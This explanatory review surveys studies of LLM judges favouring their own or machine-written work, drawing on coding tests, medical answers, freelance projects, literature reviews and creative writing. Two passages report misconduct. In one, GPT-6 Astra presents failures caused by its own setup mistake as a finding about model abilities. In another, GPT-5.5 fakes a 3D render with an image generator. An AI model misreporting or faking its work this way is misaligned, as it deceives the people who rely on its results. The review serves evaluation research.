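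One study looked only at criteria that a piece of work had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. It then divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all work gets a ratio of 1, so leniency alone doesn't count as bias.

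On the writing tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. Using a checklist reduced self-preference considerably compared with choosing between two answers, but did no better than giving a single overall mark. So the benefit seems to come more from judging each work separately than from breaking the mark into small parts.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on the programming tests was much larger, and Pombal and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain it. They grouped the code samples by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and seven in the next, though it fell to zero in the easiest. Difficulty explains part of the bias, but not most of it. Shared error could account for much of the rest.

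The researchers also tested medical conversations using criteria written by people, some of them subjective, such as tone. No program can check these criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges as the standard. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself 0.2 too few. Judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, so a checklist is less useful the more subjective its criteria are.

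### Comparing answers of equal quality

Most creative work has no answer key. Researchers can instead pair the judge's own work with other work of the same quality, so that neither deserves to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this without relying on human ratings.

Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

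They subtracted a baseline from this rate. To get the baseline, they had the model compare two equal answers by other models, named one the target, and counted how often the model chose the target both times. A positive difference means the model favours its own answers.

| Model | Chose its own both times | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
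| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 failed a test of basic competence, which required them to pick the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, so their preferences mean little. Two of those seven, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, did about as well as chance. That is hard to believe of such capable models, and having to reply with a single letter may have caused their low scores.

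Imprecise matching is a weakness. GPT-5 and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. In a check with deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the automatic method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal. That is respectable, but many pairs matched as equal must still contain a better answer.

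The baseline can't remove the effect of a judge's general preferences in style, although Yang and colleagues also say that it does. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and writes long answers itself will nearly always choose its own. In pairs by other models, the target is the longer answer only about half the time, so the baseline is about 50% and the preference for length appears as a self-preference of up to 50 percentage points. The baseline corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but not for a consistent preference that favours the judge's own work.

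To reduce the bias, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately on each of the five qualities, then took the majority. Across four models that strongly favoured themselves, they reported an average reduction in bias of 31.5%. The method takes little effort to try, but most of the improvement came from one model. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the reduction for the other three must have averaged less than 20%.

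### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

A judge's taste is easier to separate from an answer's quality when several judges rate the same answer. Awuni and colleagues first compared the support each judge gave its own model family with the support it gave other families. The Qwen judge looked very biased (+0.160) and the Yi judge looked fair (−0.004), but the measure mostly tracked which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

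They then compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's bias had looked larger than it was because its answers were strong, while Yi's had been hidden because its answers were weak. The estimated family preference didn't shrink when they took account of blind human verdicts on a subset of the answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* applies the same principle in its standardised scores for image captions.

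*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the principle to medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked about their patients' care. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The table shows the average places for four of the models, calculated from the published results.

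| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Share of rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 chose its own answers most often, but the other judges also ranked them best overall, so this was largely justified. GPT-5.6 Sol chose its own answers less often and with much less justification. But the measure can't show which of the two is more biased, because the other judges already gave Opus's answers an average rank of second. Opus could move them up by only about one place, and it did so almost every time.

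Rankings and marks can also give different results. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.2 places higher. It must have marked other models' answers even further below the other judges' marks. Someone who looked only at Terra's marks for its own answers would have concluded that it underrated them.

The bias hardly changed when the judges received no marking criteria (1.26 places), and it was smaller but still present in 200 simulated consultations (0.53 to 0.62 places). Doctors haven't yet finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment has so far shown that the judges disagree in ways that favour their own answers, but not which judges are medically right.

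### Which method would work for pictures?

Answer keys can help check details of a picture, such as whether it contains the four apples someone asked for, but not whether it is original or beautiful. Checklists have the same limit, because people would still have to supply the correct answers on matters of taste. Matching works of equal quality and having several judges rate the same works are much better suited to judging pictures, provided that people's ratings decide which works are equal.

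A proper test would need a unified model, which can both draw pictures and judge them. It would also need pictures by people, by another model from the same developer, and by rival systems. *EduIllustrate*, in which GPT-5 and Gemini marked each other's illustrated lessons, came close but had no human work or human ratings.

All the pictures should answer the same brief in the same medium, with similar tools. Otherwise a judge that penalises rough sketches would appear to be biased against human work, which is a possible explanation for Orwig and Beaty's results. People who don't know who made the pictures should rate them on several qualities, and researchers should match human and AI pictures on each one. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that models and people weight qualities differently, so two pictures with the same overall rating may differ on the qualities that most affect the judge's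 score. Visual faults should be rated separately, because the AI judge in *ImagenWorld* (2026) penalised unreadable text and similar defects too lightly, even though it agreed with people on most qualities about as well as people agreed with each other.

Matching by noisy ratings creates a less obvious problem. Suppose a system's own drawings average 4.0 and a rival's average 3.0, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 within each set. A researcher pairs two drawings that both scored 4.0. The rival's drawing is well above its usual standard, and part of that is probably luck. The best estimate of its real quality is

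3.0 + 0.8 × (4.0 − 3.0) = 3.8

The system's own drawing is at its usual standard, so the best estimate for it stays at 4.0. An accurate judge would prefer that drawing, and the researcher would mistake this for self-preference. To prevent that, one group of people should supply the ratings for matching, and a second group should check that the matched sets are equal.

The judge should then score each picture in a fresh session, without labels or signatures. If people rate every matched set at 4.0, different biases would produce different patterns, as in these invented scores:

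| What the judge favours | Its own pictures | Same developer's | Rival systems' | People's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Its own work | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Its family's work | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All machine-made work | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The last three rows differ only in the scores for other models' pictures, and real results can be just as hard to tell apart. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* examined Laurito and colleagues' results on product, paper and film descriptions. It found that the models shared a preference for machine-written text, but detected no additional preference for a model's own text.

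The second row might still not show bias, because the system's pictures might have a feature that every AI judge rewards. The researchers therefore need to have the same pictures scored by a judge that drew none of them and isn't related to the system. If that judge also gives the system's pictures 0.4 points more than the rest, only 0.2 of the 0.6 points is left as possible self-preference. If the difference in the judge's scores between two matched pictures has a standard deviation of one point, the researchers would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

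Removing the labels may not hide who made the pictures. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), in June 2026 the best models were about as good as young adults at telling AI portraits from real photographs, and newer models have since become better than young adults. Once scoring is finished, the researchers should ask the judge who made each picture. If it overrates its own pictures just as much when it attributes them to someone else, recognition is unlikely to be the cause.

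## Do recent models notice when human work is better than theirs?

Recent models often don't notice when human work is better than theirs, though not always because they favour themselves. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results for six models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

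This error is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to check its own work before handing it over. The models were comparing their own work with human work, so self-preference could explain the error, but so could source bias or a failure to see why the human work is better.

### The tasks at Epoch

An earlier round of the same project illustrates the work involved. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would.

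In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if an employee had submitted it. The standard comes from people who do this work professionally, but it includes Epoch's house style, so another organisation might accept some of the work that Epoch would not.

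One task was to design a graphic, with many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Fable 5.1's chart was cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. A judge that rewards charts for containing more information would prefer Fable's. If Fable had that taste, it would prefer its own chart even without a bias towards its own work.

Epoch also drops tasks that models can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Dropping such tasks makes sense for measuring what models still can't do, but the remaining tasks would make a poor test of judgement. If human work is better on nearly all of them, a judge can be right nearly every time by always picking the human work. A fair test needs some cases where the model's work is better.

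### Overrating work with nothing to compare it to

Models also overrate their work when they have no human version to compare it with. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup mistake had caused them.

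*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a case where human work was measurably better. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

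This is overconfidence, which is different from preferring one's own work to something better. A model could think its method was twice as good as it was and still recognise that the human method was better once it saw it. A model could also rate its own work modestly but prefer it because it rated other work even lower. Neither example shows which version the models would have chosen if they had seen both.

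### An AI judge for freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index compares human and AI work on 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include floor plans, 3D models, animations, audio and data analysis. A paid professional has completed each one, and human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good.

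Such evaluations are expensive, so the organisation behind the index tried to automate them. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, describes the resulting judge, an AI agent that opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work. The judge always assessed the AI's version, with the professional's as the reference, so it wasn't choosing blindly between two unlabelled works.

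Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the work by four earlier systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max). The team adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge accepted about the same share of that work, then used the same threshold to judge work by two newer models. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of projects. The last column gives a range because the totals don't show which projects the judge accepted.

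| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | People's rejections that the judge agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 182 to 197 of 225 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 175 to 195 of 220 |

The judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. It wrongly accepted GPT-5.5's work at least 28 times and Opus 4.8's at least 25 times. The Center for AI Safety concludes that human judges are still necessary, which seems right for anyone who needs to know how many projects a model can complete.

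But the last column also shows that the judge usually noticed when the human work was better. When people rejected the AI's version, the judge rejected it too in roughly 80% to 88% of cases. This is one of the better results for AI judges, but a judge that rejected everything would score 100%, so we would also need to know how many of the 15 and 20 good deliverables it accepted, which we can't work out from the totals.

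For the same reason, the calibration was a weak check. The threshold was set so that the judge accepted the same share of the earlier work as humans did, which doesn't ensure that it accepted the right projects. A judge that accepted 3.3% of that work at random would also have matched the human rate.

### Why did the judge fail on newer work?

The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's poor command of professional software. To assess a 3D project properly, a judge has to open it and inspect the geometry, and current agents are weak at this. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake the picture that the 3D model should have produced. A judge that looked only at this picture would have rated the work too highly.

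This explains why a judge makes mistakes, but does not by itself explain why it made so many more of them on the newer models. Appearances may have improved faster than the underlying work. Suppose the quality of the deliverables follows a bell curve. If 3.3% of the earlier work clears a bar, that bar is 1.84 standard deviations above the average. The judge put 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work above the same bar, which implies that the average rose by 0.92 standard deviations. People put 6.25% above it, which implies a rise of only 0.30. For Opus 4.8, the figures are 0.95 and 0.46. On this rough calculation, the judge was right that the work had improved, but its ratings imply two or three times as much improvement as people's ratings do.

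The way the team ran the newer models may have made this worse. Agents tended to overrate their own work, so the team added a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but it would have removed mainly the faults that an AI can find. An AI judge that misses the same faults as the critic would then find little wrong with the finished work.

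The Center for AI Safety doesn't make this connection, and it is only a possibility. An easy test would be to have the judge assess work that the same models produced without a critic. If the judge's acceptance rate fell much closer to people's, the critic would explain much of the difference.

### Did its errors favour AI work?

The judge accepted AI work that fell short of the professional's, but it is much less clear that it did so because an AI had made the work. Every deliverable it had to accept or reject came from an AI, so a judge that was too lenient with everyone would have made the same errors. The team could check this by hiring a second freelancer for some of the projects and having the judge compare that person's work with the original professional's. If the judge wrongly accepted inferior human work as often as inferior AI work, it would be lenient but show no source bias.

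Self-preference is hard to assess because the team calls the judge a "frontier agent" without naming its model. But the judge accepted 28 more of an OpenAI model's projects than people did, and 25 more of an Anthropic model's, so a preference for one company's work can't explain both results.

The judge put the models in nearly the right order. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's, and a perfect match would give 1, although the team says it ranked them "correctly". The judge is therefore still useful for deciding which of two AI models is better. Its errors are most likely to hurt freelancers, because an employer who relied on it would overestimate how much of their work an AI could do.

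The automated grader for OpenAI's GDPval, another test based on professional work, came closer to matching human experts. It agreed with them about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, though OpenAI still doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. An average agreement rate can also hide a bias towards AI or human work, because it counts mistakes in favour of either one equally.

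### Literature reviews: a judge that reversed the experts' order

AI judges seem to do worse on text that reads well. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and a Qwen model assess literature reviews (summaries of the research on a topic), some written by people and others by AI systems. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but Qwen rated them 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts.

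These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one side will beat another. On the usual scale, the lower-rated side's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. With a difference of 2,180 points, a human draft would beat GPT-5.2's about once in 280,000 comparisons. No one could measure such a small chance with a realistic number of drafts, so the exact ratings mean little. What they do show is that human drafts did extremely badly with a judge that was supposed to stand in for people who liked them best.

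Alibaba develops Qwen and OpenAI develops GPT-5.2, so this wasn't self-preference. *LitReview Arena* calls it "AI to AI bias" and suggests that the judge mistook the fluency of AI text for quality. That is plausible, and would fit the evidence that judges reward wording they find predictable. But the AI drafts may also have been longer, for example, and the ratings alone can't show which feature Qwen preferred.

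Qwen's verdicts correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on how well a draft covered the literature, which mostly means checking whether it includes the expected papers. Qwen had much more trouble judging whether the sources supported the claims, whether the structure was good, and whether the suggestions for research were worthwhile. On these it struggled to distinguish good analysis from plausible but wrong statements. If the human drafts were better mainly because of their analysis, Qwen would have missed the main reason to prefer them.

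*LitReview Arena* concludes that such a judge is unreliable for comparing human and AI work "without calibration". Calibration may not last, however, since in the freelance projects a threshold that worked for one generation of models failed on the next. Marking down every AI draft by a fixed amount could also rank the human drafts above the AI ones again without making Qwen any better at recognising a good draft. The four rated examples may have had a similar effect on GPT-4o's judgements of the 1,000 drawings.

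### Legal exams: high marks for weak answers

An AI judge can also miss serious faults in work by other AI models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models take the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o and the official examining committee, which normally decides who passes, both marked the answers.

GPT-4o gave every answer a higher mark than the committee did. Its marks also varied little between answers. It gave 90 points to Claude's answer and 85 to a much worse one by Bielik, a Polish model. GPT-4o and the committee mostly agreed on style and use of language. Their marks differed because the committee found many weaknesses in the legal substance that GPT-4o overlooked.

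This comparison included no answers from human candidates, so it can't show a preference for AI work. GPT-4o also gave its highest mark to a competitor's model, which doesn't suggest that it favours its own family. But the result shows how an AI judge could underrate a good human lawyer. If the lawyer's answer is better than an AI's in substance but only equal in style, a judge that assesses mostly style will rate the two as equally good.

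### Product descriptions, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues found that their AI judges preferred unlabelled AI descriptions more strongly than people did. They based their experiment on studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers typically send employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's name.

The comparison with hiring is imperfect. An employer has no good reason to treat identical applications differently, but these descriptions differed in more than who wrote them, and a judge should pick the better-written one. It is therefore important to compare the AI judges' choices with people's. For papers and films, people also chose GPT-4's version more often than not, so the AI judges exaggerated a preference that people shared.

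Products were the only category in which people chose the AI version less than half the time. This part of the experiment looks most like a failure to notice better human work, but the standard was the tastes of 13 people rather than the judgment of advertising experts. GPT-4 judged its own text in some comparisons, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no extra preference for a model's own text in these results.

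The experiment is more worrying for its possible consequences than as proof of bad judgement. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax": if AI systems decide which products or papers get attention, people may have to pay for AI help with their writing to compete. That could happen even if the AI-written descriptions were no better than the human ones.

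### Whose opinion makes the human work better?

Experts and ordinary readers can disagree about whether human creative writing is better than AI writing. In an experiment reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes competed against three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. The judges were all people and didn't know who had written what.

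When the models worked only from a prompt, the 28 expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained the models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

A hypothetical AI judge that always picked the AI text would agree with the experts 17.3% of the time on the first set and 62% on the second. The same behaviour would look poor on the first set and reasonably good on the second. The lay judges would agree with it more often than not on both. A high rate of choosing AI writing is therefore not evidence of bias until the researchers say which people they are comparing the judge with and which AI wrote the texts.

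Experts also agree with each other more than general readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a closely related experiment with 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 general readers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

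When prompted models wrote the AI texts, general readers chose the AI text for quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. These readers agreed little with one another, so this is a slight average preference among people with very different tastes. An AI judge that chose the AI text 95% of the time would share this preference but greatly exaggerate it, and would contradict the trained readers, who strongly preferred the human texts.

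Whether experts are the better standard depends on the kind of work. They clearly are for a literature review or a legal exam, because a general reader may not notice that a claim is false. But the opinions of a novel's intended readers, or of the customers an advertisement is aimed at, should count at least as much as those of experts.

AI judges can favour a distinguished human writer when ordinary readers don't. When the texts were unlabelled, Haverals and Martin's AI judges chose Raymond Queneau's versions over GPT-4's slightly more than half the time, while people chose them a little less than half the time. The judges slightly overrated Queneau by those readers' standard, but literary critics might well have agreed with the judges.
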